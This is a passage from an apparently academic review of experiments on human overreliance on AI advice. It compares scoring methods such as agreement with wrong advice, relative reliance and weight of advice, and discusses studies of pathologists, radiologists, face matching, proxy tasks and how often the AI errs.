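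Steyvers and Kumar make a related argument about people who reject good advice. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on human judgement, even though the algorithm was more accurate. Participants chose only once and never learned how their choice turned out. Other researchers took the result as evidence of a general "algorithm aversion", but Steyvers and Kumar note that experiments with many choices, including their own laboratory's, have not confirmed one. The apparent aversion seems to have depended partly on how many chances people had to choose.

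Research on cooperation offers a stronger example. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024) criticises social and behavioural scientists for testing theories one experiment at a time and trusting that the findings will eventually fit together. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) instead varied 14 features of a game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Players decided how much to contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group, and in some versions they could punish one another. Depending on the features, allowing punishment raised the group's welfare by up to 43% or lowered it by up to 44%. A researcher who ran only one condition could have reached either conclusion. Automation bias may not vary as much, but a single experiment can't show whether it does.

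Like the general view, the design view can become too flexible, because a critic could blame some feature of any experiment for the bias it finds. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues name particular features in their explanations, which is useful because other researchers can remove those features and check whether the bias remains.

### What should happen when a feature is removed

If familiarity protected people from overreliance, replacing everyday objects with something most people don't know, such as species of moth, should increase it. The experimenter would need to keep the AI's accuracy the same and adjust the noise so that people working alone did about as well as before. Otherwise, people might follow the AI more often just because they had become less accurate than it was. The increase should be largest among people who are sure of their answers when they are wrong and unsure when they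 are right, because the explanation depends on people knowing their own limits.

If the confidence prompt made people deliberate, replacing the three confidence buttons with a single "submit" button should increase overreliance and make people answer faster. If neither changes, the prompt measured confidence without affecting how people used the advice.

If feedback taught people when to trust the AI, overreliance should rise when the correct answer no longer appears. Participants in the original experiment should also have followed more of the AI's mistakes in the first block of images than in the last, because they began without knowing how good it was. If they avoided its mistakes equally well from the start, feedback can't have taught them when to trust it. The companion paper doesn't settle this, because Tejeda and colleagues did not model how people's strategies changed over the session.

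Supporters of the general view would expect each of these changes to have a smaller effect. They would also expect substantial overreliance even with all three features in place, if participants had other work to do and the AI rarely failed.

Removing one feature at a time could still give a misleading answer, because the features may substitute for one another. Steyvers and Kumar report that people can learn how far to rely on an AI without feedback, by seeing how it does on cases where they are confident of the answer. Someone who sees a clear picture of a dog doesn't need the experimenter to say that the AI was wrong to call it a bear. Removing feedback might therefore make little difference with everyday photographs and a large difference with moths. A researcher who tested only everyday photographs might wrongly conclude that feedback doesn't matter.

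Feedback also affects whether researchers can call an error a bias. Participants who have no other information about the AI's accuracy need feedback to work out when to follow its advice, and Hullman and colleagues point out that they need a lot of it because they learn little from each case. If participants overrely on the AI more without feedback, they may be less careful, or they may be making reasonable guesses about an AI they know less about. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would have to tell the groups with and without feedback beforehand how accurate the AI is and how far they can trust its confidence.

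## How overreliance is scored and when advice is shown

Researchers score overreliance differently, so two of them can observe the same person using the same AI and disagree about whether that person overrelied on it. Their choice of score depends on when participants see the advice, because most scores require knowing what the person would have answered without it.

A hypothetical participant, Ana, can show how much the scores differ. She answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone, sees an AI's answer to each one, and then gives a final answer. Ana's first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 60 questions. Only Ana is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and neither is right on 10. Ana alone therefore scores 70 and the AI scores 80. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 90.

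When the AI agrees with her, Ana keeps her answer. When it disagrees, she switches to its answer on 16 of the 20 questions where it is right, and keeps her own on 5 of the 10 where she is right. Her final score is 60 + 16 + 5 = 81. This is higher than she or the AI would have scored alone, but she also gives up half of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

### Agreement with wrong advice

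The simplest score is a proportion:

Agreement with wrong advice = wrong recommendations that match the person's final answer ÷ all wrong recommendations

Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 questions and Ana's final answer matches it on 15 of them, giving her an overreliance score of 75%. That score overstates how much the AI misled her, because on 10 of those 15 questions she had chosen the same wrong answer before she saw the AI's. She would have agreed with half of its errors without seeing its advice.

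Researchers are split on whether to count such cases. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that 10 used what they call the traditional view, which counts any wrong answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Another 10 left out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Ana made 15 overreliance errors by the first method and 5 by the second. The other two experiments used the label "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, so the word can mean opposite things in different papers.

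A comparison group working without the AI can show how much of the agreement with its errors is coincidence. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people working alone made few errors on the images the AI got wrong, so coincidence can explain little of the agreement.

### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores that use only the cases where the person and the AI first disagree:

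Relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Ana's relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 5 out of 10, or 50%. A perfect judge of the advice would score 100% on both.

Schemmer and colleagues also suggest calling reliance appropriate if the person with the AI is more accurate than either one alone, which is the same as synergy. Ana meets this standard with 81, although she abandoned half of her correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

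The two ratios are informative only together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

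Participants without highlighting kept 72% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, the same participants switched to the AI's answer only 30% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They switched almost as often, 28% of the time, when it was wrong and they were right. Someone who ignored the reviews and switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have scored nearly the same. The participants' high relative self-reliance therefore reflected a general reluctance to switch more than good judgement.

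With highlighting, people switched to right answers 39% of the time and to wrong ones 31% of the time. This gap was wider than it was without highlighting, which suggests that highlighting helped people a little to tell good advice from bad. They also improved on their first answers by about 2.5 percentage points, while people without highlighting got about 1.6 points worse. Neither group met the standard for appropriate reliance.

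A design change can also improve one ratio while worsening the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A researcher who measured only one ratio could have called the examples helpful or harmful, depending on which one.

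Combining the two kinds of success into one score doesn't solve this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the combined score, even if they follow it blindly.

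### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues separate two mistakes that the other scores mix together. The first is following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The second is following it about as often as one should, but in the wrong cases.

Their measure starts with the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI:

Reliance level = disagreements in which the person follows the AI ÷ all disagreements

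Ana and the AI disagree on 30 questions. She follows the AI on 21 of them (16 rightly and 5 wrongly), so her reliance level is 70%. Someone who always knew which of them was right would follow the AI on 20 of the 30, or 67%, so Ana overrelies slightly.

To find out what each mistake costs, Guo and colleagues compare the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is 80 in this example.
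- The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. Here it is at most 90.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone with the same reliance level as the real person. Someone who had to follow the AI on 21 disagreements would choose the 20 where it was right and one where it was wrong, and score 89.

The losses are then:

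Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Ana's reliance loss is (90 − 89) ÷ 10, or 0.1. Her discrimination loss is (89 − 81) ÷ 10, or 0.8. Nearly all of her missed opportunity comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

Two more imaginary participants, Ben and Carla, have the same first answers as Ana and the same AI. Ben follows the AI on every disagreement except one, where he keeps his correct answer. Carla never gives up a correct answer, but she accepts only 11 of the AI's 20 corrections.

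| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score out of 100 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 100% | 55% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Reliance level | 70% | 97% | 37% |
| Reliance loss | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

All three are equally accurate, but Ben follows the AI far too often, Carla far too rarely, and Ana at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. If automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's advice, Ben fits that definition much better than Ana. Counting how often each person followed wrong advice would still record overreliance for both Ben and Ana.

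The benchmark of 90 assumes that Ana could tell from each question whether she or the AI was right. If all 30 disagreements looked the same to her, her best strategy would be to follow the AI every time, because it is right in two-thirds of them. She would score 80 and give up all ten of her correct answers. By that standard, she relied on the AI too little, and her extra point was luck. Whether her behaviour counts as overreliance therefore depends on what she could have noticed.

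Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. The upper estimate treats every case as unique, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knows who was right. The lower estimate groups similar cases, so the decision-maker knows only which party tends to be right in each group. Their conclusions about three published experiments held under both estimates.

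In one of these, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and making people more suspicious of it in general would not have fixed that.

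In another of the experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from adding human judgement. The participants therefore had little chance of achieving synergy, however well they used the advice.

### Advice in the form of numbers

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers use a different score:

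Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, sees an estimate of 600 km and changes the answer to 460 km. The weight of advice is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational amount, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single one. By that standard, people generally take too little advice, which seems to contradict automation bias.

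The two findings are compatible because weight of advice covers all advice, good and bad, while overreliance concerns only wrong advice. The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so it measures how much influence the advice had, not whether that much influence was warranted. Moving to 460 km made the estimate worse if the cities are 410 km apart, but the person should have moved further if they are 550 km apart. The weight is 0.3 in both cases.

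Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. A group would average 0.3 if everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or if three people in ten adopted it outright and the others ignored it.

### What the noisy-image test rules out

Ana, Ben and Carla would all pass the test for automation bias that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used in the noisy-image study, because each scores one point more than someone who always chooses the AI's answer. The test can rule out total deference but not frequent overreliance, since Ben passes despite accepting 29 of the 30 recommendations that contradicted him.

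It can also make people look more deferential than they are. Someone who switched to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20 questions where the AI was right, and kept their own on 5 of the 10 where it was wrong, would score 80, the same as the AI. That score would suggest total deference, although they had rejected a third of the advice that contradicted them.

The test is easiest to pass when the AI is poor. People would have beaten classifier A, the weakest of the three in the study, even if they had ignored it. Their improvement over their unaided accuracy is better evidence, but Ana also improved, by 11 points, while giving up half of her correct answers that the AI contradicted.

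Participants in the noisy-image study also came close to the ceiling, which is the score from counting an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. How close a score looks to that ceiling depends on the baseline. Ana's score of 81 is 90% of her ceiling. Her gain is just over half of what was possible when measured from her unaided score of 70, but a tenth when measured from the AI's score of 80.

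People can overrely on an AI a lot and still have good overall accuracy, though none of this shows that the participants did overrely. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know what people would have answered alone.

### Asking for an answer first

A judge-advisor design provides this information directly, but few people work this way. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues call the design "somewhat artificial", because the purpose of an AI assistant is to reduce people's workload and improve their decisions.

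The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed was by Fogliato and colleagues, who tested whether people use AI advice differently when they answer first. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people's overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level, without helping them choose when to rely on it.

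The timing of advice complicates comparisons between experiments. If a study that asks participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice finds less overreliance than a study that doesn't, the timing could explain the difference, even if the participants and the AI were equally good in both.

### Inferring the missing answer

When the advice is on screen from the start, researchers have to infer how often people switch to it. The statistical model that Tejeda and colleagues applied to the noisy-image task does this in two steps.

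The first step uses the images that people classified without the AI, with about 15 people for each image. From these answers the model estimates the probability *p* that a particular person would classify a particular image correctly:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *s* × *a* − *d*

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the image's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the image separates more able people from less able ones.

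The next step covers images with advice. The model assumes that people who would have chosen the AI's answer anyway stick with it, and that people who would have chosen something else switch to the AI's answer with probability *r*. When the AI is right, a person can therefore end up with the correct answer in two ways, by knowing it already or by switching:

Probability of a correct final answer = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

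Suppose a group of people would get half of certain images right alone, but get 80% right when the AI gives the correct answer. Then 0.5 + 0.5 × *r* = 0.8, so *r* is 0.6. We can infer, without having observed any switches, that they switched to the AI's answer in about 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have been wrong.

When the AI is wrong, the model also has to account for people who would have made the same mistake alone. It assumes that their errors are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories, so someone who is wrong half the time would match the AI's wrong answer by chance only about 3% of the time. On Ana's yes-or-no questions, that figure would be 50%, so the method works much better with many possible answers.

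Assuming that errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers is still a simplification. If a blurred bear looks like a dog to both people and the AI, they will often agree on "dog" independently, and the model will wrongly count some of this agreement as people switching to the AI's answer.

Tejeda and colleagues estimated *r* separately for each combination of three levels of human confidence, four levels of AI confidence and three classifiers. For images with advice, the model also had to infer how confident people would have been alone. To check the results, they ran a judge-advisor version of the task with 75 other people and counted their switches directly. The pattern was similar to the one the model had inferred.

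Accuracy was similar too. People who answered before seeing the advice scored 56%, 61% and 65% with classifiers A, B and C, each within three points of the score for people who saw it immediately. Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence of a difference, but with only 20 to 25 people per classifier in each version, they could have missed a small one. On this task, at least, asking for a first answer does not seem to have determined how well people used the AI.

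The model estimates people's strategies, so it can show that they had a sensible one, but not how often they overrelied or how many correct answers they gave up. Its switching probability depends on confidence and on the classifier, but not on whether the advice was right. If people noticed some of the AI's confident mistakes by looking carefully at the image, the model would average those cases with the ones where they rightly accepted confident advice.

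### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Designers can also withhold advice until people ask for it or seem to need it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model supplied the advice, which was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew the advice could be wrong but not how often.

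In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it only 27% of the time. When they did, they followed it more than they followed advice that appeared automatically. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, so this doesn't mean that asking made them more deferential.

When participants didn't ask for the AI's advice, they avoided more of its errors but also missed more of its correct answers. Overall accuracy was about the same in both arrangements.

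In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. For some pairs of faces they also saw a similarity score, while for others they saw the score only if they requested it. They requested it for 20% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, so they may have sensed that some verdicts were wrong. After requesting a score, they followed the verdict less often. They did significantly worse on pairs where the verdict was right, but not significantly better on pairs where it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that scores on request reduced overreliance, but the evidence for a benefit is weak.

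The third experiment tested selective advice. Its 86 participants judged 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with immediate advice, and 40 where they answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They could then change their answer.

| Share of all decisions | Immediate advice | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice they had seen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
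| Gave the AI's wrong answer without seeing its advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| Total matching the AI's wrong answer | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |

Selective advice cut overreliance by more than half when overreliance was scored as following wrong advice that people had seen, but increased it by a third when it was scored as ending up with the AI's wrong answer. The difference comes from cases where the person and the AI independently made the same mistake. The AI showed no advice in these cases, so nothing prompted the person to look again.

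The choice of denominator also changes the conclusion about how people use correct advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. People accepted about 94% of correct advice when it appeared immediately, compared with 59% when it appeared only after a disagreement. But the second figure covers only pairs where people had already reached a different answer, which is when they are hardest to persuade. As a share of all decisions, they rejected correct advice less often when advice was selective. Selective advice also made them significantly more accurate than immediate advice across all the pairs where the AI was right, but significantly less accurate where it was wrong.

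The first answers provide an estimate of how much harm the wrong advice did. The AI was wrong on three pairs in each set of 40, or 258 decisions per arrangement across all participants. In the selective arrangement, people were wrong on about 66 of these decisions before seeing advice and about 97 after. With immediate advice, people were wrong on about 73. Compared with the unaided first answers, there were about 7 extra errors with immediate advice and about 31 with selective advice.

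By this measure, selective advice, which was supposed to protect people from the AI's mistakes, exposed them to more harm. The numbers are small, and people may have taken less care over a first answer when they expected to see the AI's advice if it differed from theirs. Total accuracy would not have shown the reversal. It was 93.2% with selective advice and about 92.3% with immediate advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

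## The choice of task

If an experimenter replaces profiles of criminal defendants with photographs of cats and dogs, participants can judge the cases for themselves. They also decide faster, so the experimenter can show them hundreds of cases instead of 20. The AI's error rate may change too. If overreliance falls, any of these changes could be the reason.

Researchers who say that automation bias "depends on the task" may mean that it depends on whether participants know enough to judge the case, whether they would make that kind of decision in real life, how many cases they see in a row, or how often the AI is wrong.

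### Whether participants can judge the case

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* offers the simplest evidence that competence matters, since the four studies without automation bias had all used experts on fitting tasks. But so had three of the nine that did find bias, although their evidence for it was much weaker. Another two had recruited people with medical training for work outside their normal tasks, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The other five had used crowd workers. (These groups add up to ten studies, not nine, because the survey's total and its breakdown list slightly different papers.)

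In the breakdown, three of the seven studies of experts on tasks that fit their expertise found bias, compared with all seven of the others. If the type of participant and task made no difference, all four studies without bias would fall in the expert group by chance only about 3.5% of the time. A bigger concern than chance is that the two groups of studies differ in other ways. Most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which even an expert can't check. Experts are also hard to recruit, and a study with few participants can easily miss a bias that exists. In a simple count, such a study is evidence against bias and has the same weight as a large one.

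To show that expertise itself protects people from automation bias, researchers would need to give experts and novices the same cases and the same AI. Two recent experiments with medical professionals show how experts behave on their own kind of work, but they do not make that comparison.

#### Pathologists

*Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 people who worked in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum required for one kind of DNA sequencing.

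Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again, this time with a real AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the rest.

The participants made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of these, they moved their estimate across the 25% line to the same side as the AI's. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times. The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of about 7%.

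The 7% rate is hard to interpret because it is a share of all 560 estimates. In many of them, the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the participant could not have given up a correct answer for a wrong one. The rate must be higher than 7% among the estimates where that was possible.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating cell percentages by eye is imprecise, and a pathologist who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate also happened to be 23%, the researchers would count this as automation bias. They would have needed a group that assessed the images twice without the AI to find out how often this happens.

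The same gap affects their test for anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. They modelled each estimate made with the AI as a mixture:

Estimate with AI = constant + 0.55 × earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

When two images had the same earlier estimate but the AI's figure was 10 points higher for one, this formula predicts a final estimate 4.4 points higher for that image. The researchers interpret the 0.44 as moderate anchoring. However, the AI's estimate and a careful second look both tend to rise and fall with the true percentage, so the formula would give the AI some weight even if participants had ignored it. Even taken at face value, 0.44 is slightly below the 50% that Bailey and colleagues regard as a sensible response to advice.

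Other results are easier to interpret as bias. Participants moved towards the AI even when its estimate was worse than their own earlier one, though less strongly. When they had only ten seconds per image, they gave up correct answers just as often (19 times in each condition), but the estimates they ended up with were less accurate, off by an average of 28 points instead of 19. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which fits the idea that expertise offers some protection.

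Participants' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI, even though those who followed it across the 25% line were more often wrong than right to do so. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit.

#### Radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that experts underused an AI. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate from chest X-rays how likely patients were to have certain abnormalities. For some cases the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions.

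The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, helped them a little.

The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their answers moved about 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them. Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without the AI to estimate how they combined its opinion with their own:

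Log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log strength of the AI's evidence

An ideal reasoner with two separate pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply those odds by four. The ideal reasoner would reach even odds, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect".

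They also found that the radiologists seemed to count some evidence twice. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so their opinions are not independent. If a faint shadow has already made the radiologist suspicious, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds little evidence. When the AI gave a probability between about 20% and 60%, the radiologists tended to raise their own estimates and became less accurate. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

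The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight, but it still misled them in some cases. This makes the two medical experiments easier to reconcile. The pathology researchers counted the correct answers that people abandoned, and they would probably have found some among the radiologists too. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, and the same comparison might have shown that the pathologists also used good advice too little. The professionals in both experiments did not simply defer to the AI, but their training did not make them immune to its errors.

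#### Skill at the task and skill at using advice

Knowing a subject well may also differ from knowing when to accept help with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI systems. They adopted a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, and missed 3.9% of their chances to accept correct help. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the AI. One strong team rejected too much good advice, one weak team accepted too much bad advice, and teams of middling skill struck the best balance.

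Strong players have more correct answers that bad suggestions could change, but they may also find it harder to believe that the AI has information they lack. The prediction that replacing everyday objects with unfamiliar ones will increase overreliance might therefore hold only for people who realise that they don't know enough to do the task.

People can also judge some kinds of AI output better than others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting advice on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from an American law school admission test. On both tasks, each participant saw ten questions and the AI was right on six.

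The researchers measured how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. When the AI's wrong answer came with an explanation written by a language model, people answered correctly on 16% of the visual puzzles and 47.5% of the logic questions. On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's wrong answer were right 27.5% of the time, so the explanations seem to have helped people catch mistakes. On the visual puzzles, explanations did not improve overall accuracy compared with the answer alone. A likely reason is that readers can look for the flaw in a written argument but have more trouble checking a verbal description of a pattern.

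Most of the errors behind the 16% may come from the difficulty of the puzzles rather than from overreliance. Participants without any AI solved only about 25% of the puzzles, so someone who ignored the AI completely would also have got most of them wrong. The logic experiment had no group without AI, so we can't make the same comparison there.

The explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, which could partly account for the difference between the tasks. With 20 people in each group, the estimates are rough. Written explanations do not help people catch errors on every verbal task. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. Highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

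### Making the decision or predicting the AI's answer

Researchers who want to know whether people understand an AI sometimes ask them to predict its answer rather than make a decision with its help. This is a "proxy task", a stand-in for the decision the AI is meant to support. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as the decisions themselves.

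Participants in both online experiments saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about a quarter of them. It explained its answers for half of the pictures by showing four other plates it had classed as similar, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw it without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

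When people who had predicted the AI's answers were asked to choose between the two AIs, 58% put more trust in the one that showed example plates and 62% would have preferred to use it. Among people who made the decision themselves, 65% put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients and 63% preferred it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The two tasks also produced different results for performance. People predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either kind of explanation. When they made the decision themselves and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with example plates but 48% with ingredient lists, even though they trusted the lists more. A researcher who had used only the proxy task would have missed this difference in overreliance.

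The proxy task can't measure overreliance because participants get a point for correctly predicting the AI's answer, even when they expect that answer to be wrong. In a real decision, they would aim to avoid repeating the AI's mistake.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the two tasks require different amounts of effort. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying how it works, so people doing the proxy task had to read the explanations. People making a decision could answer after only glancing at the recommendation. Participants in the proxy experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making decisions avoided that work by accepting the recommendation.

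The experiment also shows that people may not need to be good at a task to notice an AI's mistakes. Without the AI, participants answered a yes-or-no question about fat correctly only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. But some of the AI's mistakes were obvious even to someone who couldn't judge fat. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example plates showed fries, so anyone who recognized the churros could see the mistake.

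To find out what participants were thinking, Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to make the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the example plates, like the people in the proxy experiment and unlike those who had made the decisions in silence. Talking may have made them study the explanations more carefully, an effect known as reactivity. But the difference could also be due to chance, because the sample was so small, or to the participants themselves, who were mostly graduate students instead of crowd workers.

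The decision experiment was also a stand-in for a real decision, because its participants were crowd workers who were not planning a meal or advising a patient. Researchers can easily match the form of a real decision by asking people to decide, but still leave out the reasons someone would have for getting it right.

### How long the series runs

In most experiments, people make one decision after another, often with no break. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) list seven papers that found overreliance in series of 20 to 50 cases. They suspect that participants get tired of checking the AI and start to agree with it. If so, researchers may be measuring boredom, and their results would not apply to a manager who consults an AI about one job applicant a week.

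To test this, the researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five and put exactly one wrong prediction in each block, so they could track overreliance throughout the series.

About half the participants read all 50 biographies in one session. The others read one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In each group, only some people saw highlighted words that explained the AI's prediction.

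Overreliance rose within a single session. According to the fitted trend line, people followed a little under half of the wrong predictions at the start and about 60% by the end. They also sped up, from about 24 seconds per biography to about 10. Practice could explain the speed, but people who were only getting better at the task should have followed fewer wrong predictions.

Short sessions did not clearly prevent overreliance. With short sessions, overreliance also rose among people who saw explanations, but fell slightly among those who did not. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overall scores between participants who had one long session and those who had ten short ones. Their analysis of the blocks suggested that people in short sessions overrelied more, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

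All of these trends are uncertain. The 47 people were split into four groups of about a dozen, so one person who followed a wrong prediction moved the group's score for that block by about eight points. The analysis also made the trends look more certain than they are by treating the blocks as separate observations, although the same few people produced all of them.

If overreliance did rise, people may have been bored, or they may have come to trust the AI more because it was right four times out of five. Breaks should reduce boredom but not trust, so the lack of a clear difference when people had breaks might point towards trust. But participants complained about having so many sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome as the long one.

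Participants in the noisy-image study classified 256 images and still used the advice well on average, so a long series does not always lead to obvious overreliance. The number of cases is a poor guide to how tired people are, because recognising an object takes less work than reading a biography. The participants also saw the correct answer after each image. With this feedback, a longer series gives people more chances to learn when the AI fails, but without it they mostly get more practice at agreeing with the AI.

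Time may matter as well as the number of cases, since complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation. Zhang and colleagues' study took about 23 minutes on average, including the questionnaires. Many online experiments are shorter, so they could finish before complacency develops. Long series are also realistic for some jobs. A radiologist may read scans all day, so an experiment with ten cases is unrealistic for that kind of work.

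### How often the AI is wrong

An experimenter can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong, so most experiments include many errors.

| Experiment | Cases with advice, per person | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong recommendations, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles or logic | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, noisy images | 192 | About a third or more | 60 or more |
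| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | 24 | 25% | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, biographies | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Vicente and Matute, tissue images | 60 | 17% | 10 |
| Skitka, flight task | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| Kokje and colleagues, faces with immediate advice | 40 | 7.5% | 3 |

Many AI tools that people use at work make mistakes far less often than those in experiments. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, someone who reviews 50 cases a day will see about one error every four working weeks. To show each participant ten errors at that rate, an experimenter would need about 10,000 cases per person. That is rarely practical, so researchers choose cases on which the AI fails or use a less accurate AI.

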